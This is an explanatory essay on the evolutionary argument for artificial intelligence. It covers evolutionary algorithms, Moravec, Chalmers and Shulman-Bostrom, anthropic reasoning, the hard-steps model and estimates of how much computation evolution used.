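# Does biological evolution show that programs could evolve general intelligence?

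## The argument and what it would have to prove

The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence holds that because natural selection produced human intelligence, people can produce it in machines. Roboticists and philosophers have made this argument since the 1970s. Some conclude only that producing intelligence cannot be extremely hard, since a process with no foresight did it. Others also expect that mutation and selection acting on computer code could produce general intelligence again. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across most of the domains that humans can handle.

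### Selection in organisms and in programs

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reproduces: the individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to take after their parents in this respect. Darwin's example was a population of wolves. A wolf with longer legs runs faster, catches more prey and raises more cubs. The cubs inherit the long legs, so after enough generations most of the wolves have long legs.

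New variation comes ultimately from mutations, which are random changes in DNA. Most mutations do harm or make no difference, and none of them occurs because the animal needs it. Any direction in the process comes from natural selection, which can build complicated organs by acting on many traits over many generations. Darwin argued that a patch of light-sensitive tissue could become an eye through a long series of small improvements.

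Lewontin's conditions do not imply that a population will evolve intelligence, or even that it will change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites cases from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which a population meets the conditions but stays the same because selection keeps several variants in balance.

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps those that do better. The computer scientists Eiben and Smith explain in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* that a programmer has to supply a data structure that can represent any candidate (in effect, its genome), a fitness function that determines which candidates the computer copies, and procedures for choosing parents and varying their offspring.

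For example, suppose someone wants a program that turns the inputs 1, 2 and 3 into 5, 8 and 11. Every candidate has the form "multiply the input by *a*, then add *b*", so its genome is the pair (*a*, *b*). The fitness function runs the candidate on the three inputs and adds up how far its answers are from the correct ones. A mutation raises or lowers one of the two numbers by one. The computer starts with four random candidates and keeps the two with the smallest totals.

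| Candidate (*a*, *b*) | Answers for 1, 2, 3 | Total error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2, 3, 4 | 15 | deleted |
| (2, 0) | 2, 4, 6 | 12 | deleted |
| (0, 5) | 5, 5, 5 | 9 | kept and copied |
| (4, 2) | 6, 10, 14 | 6 | kept and copied |

Each survivor now produces one mutated copy. Say that (4, 2) produces (4, 1), with an error of 3, and (0, 5) produces (1, 5), with an error of 5. Both offspring have smaller errors than either parent, so the parents drop out and the round begins again. A later mutation from (4, 1) to (3, 1) leaves the error at 3, and another, to (3, 2), brings it to zero. The computer never needed to contain the rule "times three, plus two".

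The same loop can also stall. If (4, 1) mutates to (4, 0) instead, the error falls to 2. All four possible single mutations from there increase the error, although a perfect program is three mutations away. A larger population that keeps some weaker candidates often escapes this trap, but not always. Eiben and Smith warn that an algorithm can formally suit a problem with no guarantee that the search "will be either effective or efficient". They also give similar fitness among similar candidates as a condition for steady improvement. Pairs of numbers mostly meet this condition, but ordinary program code often does not, because one wrong character can stop a program from running.

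The example also differs from nature in that a person wrote the fitness function and so decided in advance what counted as success. The wolves' fitness was just the number of cubs they left. Anyone who hopes to evolve general intelligence in a computer has to either write a test that rewards it or build a world in which it helps programs reproduce.

### From Turing to Chalmers

The comparison between evolution and programming is about as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested building a simple "child machine" and then educating it. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Turing expected this process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it, rather than relying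 on random mutations. In this passage, Turing uses evolution as a model for the project, not as evidence that it would succeed.

Hans Moravec, who was working on computer vision at Stanford, took that step in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He surveyed clever animals from octopuses and crows to elephants, argued that intelligence had arisen independently in vertebrates and mollusks, and suggested that it might be easier to construct than people assumed. He wrote that the existence of several examples should give "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared this to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an airplane.

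Moravec cared more about the flight comparison's second point, that flight is extremely difficult with a weak engine, but even a shingle will fly with a strong enough one. He estimated that the computers of 1976 were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and blamed much of the field's disappointing progress on that gap. On this view, animals showed that the goal was reachable, and progress toward it would come mostly from faster hardware.

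The essay also explains how evolution could have found such complicated designs. To find the best arrangement of many parts in one go, a search must usually examine a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Building in stages requires examining far fewer. With thirty parts and two options for each, there are about a billion complete designs. If the parts fall into six groups of five, and a search can settle each group separately, it has to examine only 6 × 32 = 192 possibilities. Moravec thought that evolution had worked this way, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs, and that the resulting designs therefore fall somewhat short of the best. Building in stages shortens the search only if the intermediate stages are worth keeping in their own right. If a group of five is useless until the other twenty-five parts are in place, selection cannot settle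 it first.

Moravec (1976) turned the idea into a rule in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a version of the essay revised in 1978. If a device is too difficult for our technology to design, we should not expect to find it in nature either, and if we do find something in nature, designing its equal is "not an impossibly difficult task". Each half is roughly the contrapositive of the other, so neither supports the other. The rule was false of the technology of 1978, since no engineer could then build a housefly. If the rule is instead about what technology will eventually make possible, it assumes what the argument is meant to establish. The revision was also more cautious about timing, replacing "in short order" with a time span like that of other technological accomplishments.

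*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a document from the computer files of the AI researcher John McCarthy, raises the early objection that current ideas might fail to yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. This fits what Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled of McCarthy, his adviser. McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. This is a serious difficulty for the argument, because the existence of brains shows that some workable design exists, but not that engineers have the ideas they need to find one. The comments also include the remark that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". This was a reply to the inference that machines should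 use neural networks because animals do, but it also gives engineers some encouragement, because it leaves them designs that evolution could never have reached.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument its most compact form. The philosopher David Chalmers used it, next to a separate argument from brain emulation, to support the claim that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. It runs as follows:

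1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "defeaters" are disasters, disinclination or active prevention. The reason given for the second premise is that evolution works without prior intelligence or forethought, so beings who have both should in principle be able to get the same result much faster.

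Chalmers lists several ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have needed superintelligent help or some other nonmechanical ingredient, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers replies by inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises, so that what evolution did is by stipulation something people might copy. This makes the second premise more plausible, but Chalmers acknowledges that anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck will now reject the first. The change weakens the first premise more than this suggests, because the original wording states a fact that nearly every biologist would accept, while the amended wording also includes an estimate of how lucky our ancestors were. We can't get that estimate from the mere fact that we are here. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case and leaves the method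 open. Artificial evolution is one possible route to AI, along with emulation, machine learning and direct programming, which Chalmers thought unlikely to succeed.

### Shulman and Bostrom's two versions

Two years later, in the same journal, Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments that earlier writers had tended to run together. They call one of them the argument from problem difficulty:

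1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

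The other is the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It keeps the first two premises and then takes a different path:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to run evolutionary algorithms that match, on a human timescale, the total optimizing work of the relevant part of natural selection.
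4. So evolutionary algorithms will before long give us some of what evolution gave, including human-level intelligence.

Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms is about what programs could evolve. If engineers built a generally intelligent machine by a quite different method, the conclusion about problem difficulty would be true, but it would still be unknown whether selection acting on code could have produced one.

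Both arguments need the premise about non-hardness, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, simple and easily found algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. Humans exist in both scenarios. The inhabitants of the one lucky planet would look back on an unbroken line of successful ancestors, just as we do. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Showing that intelligence was not hard to evolve therefore takes more evidence than the fact that it evolved here.

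The inference that engineers could do what evolution did also needs its own support. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone might accept it out of optimism about human problem solving, but the evidence for that optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Enough optimism would make evolution irrelevant, since we could expect sufficiently clever engineers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind search.

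In a set of slides on the same subject, Shulman treats evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. Evolution has large populations and many generations, but it explores only nearby improvements at random. People have less time and fewer resources, but they have theory, planning and foresight. Human civilization achieved fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are very hard for evolution to create. These examples show that foresight sometimes lets people far outperform evolution, but not that it does so on every problem, and Shulman allows that the speedup may vary between problems. The bound may also be loose. Even with a very large speedup, a problem that took evolution an astronomical number of trials could still be much too hard for people.

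Flight is the clearest example of foresight outperforming evolution. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes an imaginary critic of early aviation who objects that birds took billions of generations to evolve, and that engineers might have to breed flying machines in the same way, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Engineers didn't have to, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only evolution can make what evolution made. Flight is weaker support for a general rule, because people who argue from it chose the example knowing that engineers had succeeded.

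The computing premise covers only the "relevant" part of natural selection because programmers can skip much of what evolution had to do. For instance, a computer runs on electricity, so nobody has to evolve a metabolism for it. Shulman and Bostrom still judged a straightforward rerun of evolution to be far out of reach, so the premise depends on how much waste a better-designed search could avoid. They could not estimate that amount, and they concluded that without an estimate a defender has to rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

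### Possible, reliable and affordable

People often call the human brain an "existence proof" for artificial intelligence. This can mean that intelligence is physically possible, that blind search reliably finds it, or that we could have enough computing power to run the search. Let *p* be the chance that one complete run of an evolutionary search produces general intelligence, and let *C* be the amount of computation a run takes. If the runs are independent, success takes 1/*p* runs on average, which requires *C*/*p* computation. Blind search can find intelligence if *p* is greater than zero, and it does so reliably if *p* is not tiny. The search is feasible for us if we have enough computing power for *C*/*p*.

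Physical processes produced humans, who are generally intelligent physical systems, so no law of nature forbids such a system, and *p* was above zero for at least one planet. Strictly, this shows only that systems made of neurons can be generally intelligent. The result extends to computers only if a machine can reproduce the relevant workings of a brain, which Chalmers defends separately in the argument from emulation.

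History does not show that the search is reliable. Observers were bound to find a success on their own planet, so that one success is by itself weak evidence about the size of *p*. A defender needs reasons to think that Earth was typical and that a population of programs would have a chance similar to that of a population of animals. The formal argument covers the second point only briefly, by assuming that the same amount of optimizing work will bring comparable results in a computer. Eiben and Smith's condition about similar candidates is one reason to doubt that it always will.

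Whether a search is practical is a separate question from how likely it is to succeed. A search certain to succeed could still need more computing power than civilization can supply, while one that succeeds once in a million runs could be practical if each run needed little enough. But if *p* is low enough, no feasible amount of computing power would suffice. If Hard Intelligence were true and computer runs did no better than planets, we would need about 10^1000 runs. Moravec's airplane example illustrates the gap between possible and practical. Birds showed people that flight was possible long before engines were good enough for powered aircraft.

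The fossil record and the abilities of living animals bear on the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Estimates of how much computation evolution used, and how much it would take to simulate a rich enough environment, bear on the premise about computing power. The mathematics of search, artificial-life experiments and attempts to evolve useful programs bear on the assumption that selection can do with code what it did with DNA. Trained AI systems provide evidence of what engineers can do without relying on the step from evolution to engineers, since engineers could succeed even if human evolution was a fluke.

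## The evolutionary record: was human intelligence a likely result?

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that intelligence was not hard to evolve. The fact that it evolved on Earth is not good evidence for this, as Shulman explains in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet where no intelligent species evolved. This would be true even if, as in the Hard Intelligence scenario, only one planet in 10^1000 produces one. The existence of flight, photosynthesis or sonar is better evidence of how hard each was to evolve. If sonar were almost impossible to evolve, for example, we would probably find ourselves on a planet without it, so the sonar of bats and dolphins is good evidence that it is not almost impossible.

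Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the same result. Suppose someone thinks intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to evolve, and then takes into account that it evolved on Earth. An observer was certain to find this under either hypothesis, so the odds stay even. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) sets out this calculation for the origin of life, along with an objection from Whitmire. Whitmire thinks we should ask how probable life on Earth was under each hypothesis before it began, not how probable it is given that we are here. Life on Earth was more probable beforehand if life starts easily, so the fact that it exists would be evidence that life starts easily. This would be right if someone had picked out Earth in advance. But we ask about Earth only because we evolved here, and in a large enough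 universe somebody would be asking about their own planet under either hypothesis.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers have not settled how to handle observation selection effects. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading approaches. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, a chosen group of observers such as humans or intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you should also favor hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do, because you exist.

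They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person gets a separate room, numbered from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 1,000. You know these rules and see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under SSA you start with a 50% probability of heads, because everyone in the reference class is in your position whichever way the coin fell. Then you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. Everyone has such a number if the coin landed heads, but only ten people in a thousand do if it landed tails. Your number is 100 times as likely given heads, so the probability of heads rises to 1/(1 + 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%. Under SIA you favor tails by 100 to 1 before you know your number, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning the number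 then favors heads by 100 to 1, so the probability of heads becomes 50%.

| | Probability of heads under SSA | Probability of heads under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you know your room number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| After you learn that it is 10 or lower | 100/101 | 1/2 |

In the case of evolution, planets take the place of the rooms. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all its members come from planets where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are, so SSA doesn't change the odds between easy and hard evolution. SIA does. If easy evolution would produce 10^1000 times as many observers like us, SIA multiplies the odds in its favor by 10^1000. Hardly any evidence could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that everything else we know made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution. Even then, a follower of SIA should happily bet ten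 billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

Many people will see this as a reason to reject SIA, because it would let us answer an empirical question, how easily brains evolve, almost a priori. Similarly, if you assign any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA implies that you should be certain you live in one.

SIA also has advantages. Shulman mentions collective betting as one motive for adopting it. If everyone in the coin-toss example bets a dollar on tails before seeing a room number, together they win a thousand dollars if the coin lands tails and lose ten if it lands heads. SIA's answer, unlike SSA's, also doesn't depend on the reference class. If the reference class contains only people who already know that they are in the first ten rooms, SSA gives 50% for heads, as SIA does.

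Even SIA does not favor the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually arose within a few hundred million years, few observers would find that it had taken 4.5 billion years on their planet, as it did on ours. If civilizations were very common, one of them might also have colonized Earth before we evolved. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. So even someone who accepts SIA can't assume that a single rerun of evolution would produce intelligence. Someone who prefers SSA has to look for evidence in the rest of Earth's history.

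### Clever animals outside our own lineage

Under SSA, we can learn from anything that did not have to evolve for us to exist. Our ancestors had to acquire learning and memory at least once, however unlikely that was, but we would exist even if octopuses had never acquired them. If octopus-level intelligence evolves on only 1% of the planets that have civilizations, we were 100 times less likely to find it here than if it evolves on all of them.

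Biologists call the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages convergent evolution. Shulman and Bostrom describe several cases among intelligent animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved extensive central nervous systems, and they use tools, remember and communicate visually. Crows and ravens, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves and deceive each other to protect their food stores. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and pass the mirror test of self-recognition.

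These animals are good evidence that evolving a crow's abilities from a simple nervous system did not take extraordinary luck. They all inherited that nervous system from the same ancestor, so they are much weaker evidence about how hard it was to evolve in the first place, and the first neurons may have required any amount of luck.

The luck could also lie in some unnoticed feature of that ancestor. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages and differ greatly in structure, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and they share some regulatory genes that their common ancestor already had. Similarly, some obscure property of the ancestral worm may have made large brains possible hundreds of millions of years later. Octopuses and crows would have inherited that property, but a population of programs would have to evolve it or get it from a programmer.

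Another problem is that similar behavior can come from different designs. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but nobody can easily extend its methods to the other things humans do. Crow or octopus brains might be limited in a similar way. If evolution could not have built on those designs to reach human-level intelligence, we can learn little about AI from how easily it found them.

No other living species has human-level abilities, so there is no convergent evolution to observe for the last part of the path to human intelligence. This would be strong evidence that the last part is difficult if other lineages had been free to evolve such abilities after we did. However, humans have driven many species to extinction and occupy the niche of the dominant tool user. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, most civilizations will be the only one on their planet,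 even if human-level intelligence evolves easily from an animal like a crow.

Shulman reduces the possibilities to three. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are worms with simple nervous systems. There may be a very difficult transition between clever animals and humans. Or the ancestral nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, and humans exist because it happened to arise on Earth. Evidence from convergent evolution cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

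Experiments with bacteria show that populations with the same starting point can evolve differently. Blizovsky (2026), in *החיים יכלו להתפתח בלעדינו* ("Life Could Have Developed Without Us"), describes the long-running experiment in which Richard Lenski and colleagues kept populations of *E. coli* in similar environments. One population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which its ancestors could not do. Zachary Blount and colleagues then restarted evolution from frozen samples of earlier generations and found that the chance of this ability appearing depended on earlier genetic changes, not only on the environment. Digesting citrate is very far from human intelligence, but the experiment shows that selection can need an earlier mutation whose importance nobody could have recognized at the time.

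### The hard-steps model

The timing of evolution is evidence about the whole path to intelligence, including the parts that all animals share. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the average time that intelligence would need to evolve on a planet like Earth with how long such a planet stays habitable. Biology determines the first and the star largely determines the second, so they have no obvious reason to be similar. The average time is therefore probably either much shorter or much longer than the habitable period. If it were much shorter, Carter reasoned, intelligence should have appeared early in Earth's history. It appeared late, so he concluded that the average time is much longer and that most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

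Carter attributed this to a small number of hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. Candidates include the origin of life and of cells with a nucleus.

Shulman and Bostrom quote a lock-picking example that the economist Robin Hanson used to explain how such steps would look in hindsight. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, and we hear only about the people who succeed. In Hanson's sample success, the two easiest locks took about 0.005 and 0.09 hours, as we might expect, but the other three took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Someone who saw only these times could not tell which lock normally takes an hour and which takes a hundred. Even a lock that would take a million years on average would take only 0.2 or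 0.3 hours in the runs that succeed.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a hard step is equally likely to happen at any moment, with an average wait of *T*. Within a period *t* much shorter than *T*, the chance that it happens is about *t*/*T*. If *n* hard steps have to happen in a fixed order, the chance that all of them happen within *t* is about

*t*^*n* / (*n*! × *T*₁ × *T*₂ × … × *T*ₙ)

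The *n*! appears because only one of the *n*! possible orders counts. Successful planets are those where all the steps happen within the habitable period *L*. The share of these planets that succeed by some earlier time *t* is the expression above divided by the same expression with *L* in place of *t*. Every *T* cancels, leaving (*t*/*L*)^*n*.

The timing on successful planets therefore does not depend on how hard the steps were. The steps are spread over the habitable period like *n* random points on a line, so the gaps between them, and the time left after the last one, are equal on average. This lets us estimate the number of steps from an estimate of how much time Earth has left.

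Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Hanson assumed that it would remain habitable for another 1.1 billion years, which makes *L* 5.6 billion years. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets where intelligence appears as early as it did here is (4.5/5.6)^7, or a little under 22%. Hanson calculated 21%. More steps would make our early arrival more surprising.

More recent climate models predict that life on Earth will last longer. In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) used three-dimensional simulations, allowed for plants that survive on very little carbon dioxide, and found that photosynthetic life could last another 1.8 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) reports that land life lasts more than 1.5 billion years in its standard simulations, unless seafloor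 weathering is both larger and more sensitive to temperature than researchers expect. The same formula gives the following results for these two estimates of the remaining time.

| Number of hard steps | Successful planets as early as Earth, with 1.1 billion years left | With 1.8 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 71% |
| 3 | 52% | 36% |
| 5 | 34% | 19% |
| 7 | 22% | 9% |
| 10 | 11% | 3% |
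| 20 | 1% | 0.1% |

Carter originally allowed for only one or two hard steps because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about ten billion years in all. Later estimates cut the remaining time to about a billion years, and *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) raised the number of steps. The newest climate models lengthen the remaining time, which lowers the number again. If the remaining time equals the average gap between hard steps, there were about four steps with 1.1 billion years left, and two or three with 1.8 billion.

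This limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. A single step with an expected wait of 10^1000 years would produce the same timing as one with an expected wait of 50 billion years. The model rules out a path that needed luck throughout. With 100 hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, only about one in three billion of the planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it as early as Earth did. So if intelligence was extremely hard to evolve, nearly all of the difficulty was in a few transitions, and ordinary selection was enough for the rest.

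The same reasoning applies to the last few million years. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. If human-level intelligence was the last of seven hard steps, the other six lie at random points in the preceding 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them falls within the last six million is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step separates us from our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Shulman thinks it unlikely that there has been more than one since the first primates, 55 to 85 million years ago.

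Even one hard step would be a problem for the argument, since there is no limit on how hard it could have been. That step may also have happened earlier than it seems. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical brain with an easy module that selection can readily improve and a hard module that appears only by extraordinary luck. An early version of the easy module works with a crude substitute for the hard one until the hard module appears, and ordinary selection can then improve the easy module. On this account, the rapid changes in our recent ancestors would be the easy part, and would depend on a lucky event long before.

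The model also makes the strong assumption that each step is permanent, but an asteroid could wipe out every organism that has taken it. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall added catastrophes that undo steps. The hard steps could then happen quickly or in clusters, so there may have been more of them than the simple model suggests. Shulman and Bostrom did not expect realistic rates of catastrophe to change the result much, because a longer period without disasters also gives evolution more chances to succeed.

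They identify a more serious gap in the hard-steps calculation. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on almost every planet, but most early designs can't evolve into human-level brains. Whichever design comes first fills the available niches and keeps better designs out. This could make intelligence extremely rare without affecting when it appears on the planets where it does evolve, so the calculation would not reveal that rarity.

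The Sun's mass is another difficulty for the model. Stars somewhat lighter than the Sun are more common and last longer. If intelligence requires three hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has eight times the chance of producing it. We should therefore expect to orbit a lighter star, unless something else makes planets around such stars poorly suited to life.

### Did humans have to wait for the environment?

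Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he found it hard to see what could then have delayed it on Earth. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues reply that Earth scientists can easily think of reasons for a delay. For most of its history, Earth was not a place where humans could have lived.

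Oxygen is their main example. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of the oxygen in today's air. The atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until 420 to 400 million years ago, after about 91% of Earth's history had passed. Animals and cells with nuclei need far less, but they probably could not have arisen before oxygen first accumulated in the atmosphere, between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. Mills and colleagues suggest that each transition happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it. If so, humans appeared late because Earth was not habitable for them until late in its history.

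They also question the evidence that any step was hard. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which people usually take as a sign that it was improbable. But there may have been other instances that left no trace. For example, biologists long believed that only the ancestors of plants and algae had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic part of the cell, until they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species. If a group that small had appeared and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know.

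A step can also be unique because the first lineage to take it prevents others from doing the same. Early photosynthetic bacteria may have outcompeted every rival before the rival's chemistry worked properly. They also added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun and so prevented it from starting again. Similarly, Mills and colleagues think human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among our close relatives, and our own species might have driven the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether we drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

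*Paulinella* is the best evidence here because it shows that an event once thought unique happened twice. For most of the other candidates, Mills and colleagues show only that a second instance may have been lost or suppressed. They don't claim that the hard-steps model is refuted or that our species was inevitable. Oxygen explains only part of the delay, because humans appeared 400 million years after they could have breathed the air. Still, Carter's argument depended on there being no good reason for a delay, and oxygen provides at least one.

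Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that any one of the transitions might have been delayed until the environment was right, but objects that this leaves two patterns unexplained. The major transitions are spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps would produce both patterns, while a series of environmental changes would produce them only by coincidence.

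The five candidates are roughly evenly spaced. Mills and colleagues calculate an average gap of 0.84 billion years between them, and the longest gaps are two or three times the shortest. That average was close to the time remaining when Earth seemed to have about a billion years left. With 1.8 billion years left, the remaining time is about twice the average gap. Five hard steps could still produce this, as the 19% in the table shows, but the match is now too weak to count for much against the alternative.

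Hanson also asks why, if no step is hard, we see no civilizations that have spread across their galaxies. If intelligence is common, something must nearly always stop it from spreading. Mills and colleagues partly answer this by noting that most people who search for alien signals do not find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky. That explains the absence of faint radio signals better than it explains the absence of civilizations large enough to see from other galaxies, which is what concerns Hanson.

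The two views can be combined. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the random hard steps but assumes that each one sets off planet-wide changes that take hundreds of millions of years. This leaves less of Earth's history for the hard steps to occur by chance, and the model gives only two or three of them on the way to humans. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) also keeps the idea of a few difficult transitions, and proposes the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks. These are close to Carter's original two candidates, the genetic code and the final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

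Telescopes may eventually settle some of this. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen-rich atmospheres. Watson expects to find only atmospheres like the early Earth's, according to Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025). In the same article, the cosmologist Paul Davies calls the case "far from proven either way". He says the origin of life remains the biggest unknown, because nobody understands the process and so nobody can estimate its odds. Oxygen on other planets would show that photosynthesis was not a hard step, but it would not show whether the evolution of human-level brains was one.

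### What this means for evolution in software

A programmer trying to evolve intelligence would want to know which steps were hard, because programs can skip some of them. Programs do not have to repeat the origin of life, since a computer can copy them from the start, and they do not need cells with nuclei or photosynthesis. If all the hard steps were of this kind, intelligence could be extremely rare among planets and still fairly easy to evolve in a computer.

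If human intelligence depended on luck in how the brain evolved, a programmer trying to evolve intelligence would face the same problem. The most worrying possibility is that the first nervous systems had some rare property that later let them evolve into human brains. Without that property, a population of programs might reach the level of a worm or a crow and go no further. The programmer would then have to run the search many times, without knowing how many runs would be enough. The programmer could try to avoid this search by copying biological neurons, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that existing models of neurons may have subtle flaws that matter.

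If Mills and colleagues are right, luck matters less and the environment matters more. Programs do not need oxygen, and during much of the time that oxygen took to accumulate on Earth, evolution was not producing better brains. A programmer could skip that time by providing suitable conditions from the beginning. But oxygen allowed large, active animals to exist, and intelligence evolved among animals that had to deal with predators, prey and each other. Nobody knows which parts of that world selection needed to produce intelligence. Organisms also made much of the environment themselves, including the oxygen, so a simulated world that its inhabitants cannot change may leave out something important.

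On either view, software has one clear advantage over evolution on Earth, where a mediocre design that came first could fill its niche and permanently keep out better ones. A programmer can guard against this by keeping populations apart, saving copies of earlier generations and restarting from any of them. If Watson is right, though, the programmer would need to provide a suitable environment and also repeat whichever of the two or three lucky steps took place in the brain.

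## Estimates of how much computation evolution used

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, a programmer repeating the search needs a computer that can finish it. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on our having one before long. To check this, several people have estimated how much computation evolution used, in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

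Estimates of how much computation evolution used depend on what you count as computation, because evolution did no arithmetic. Most are based on the activity of nervous systems, since a programmer would have to simulate brains to find out which ones work best. Others are based on the DNA that cells read, or on how much computation the sunlight reaching Earth could have powered. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁶.

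### Nervous systems

Shulman and Bostrom start with insects because they are so numerous, with about 10^19 alive at any time. Many small insects have only a few thousand neurons, but to avoid an underestimate, Shulman and Bostrom assume that every insect has as many as a fruit fly, about 10^5. That makes 10^24 insect neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, for a total of 10^25. Humans add little to this total. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

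The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behavior realistically, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that, or up to about 10^10 FLOP/s. Models that treat whole groups of neurons as units can take as little as about 1 FLOP/s per neuron.

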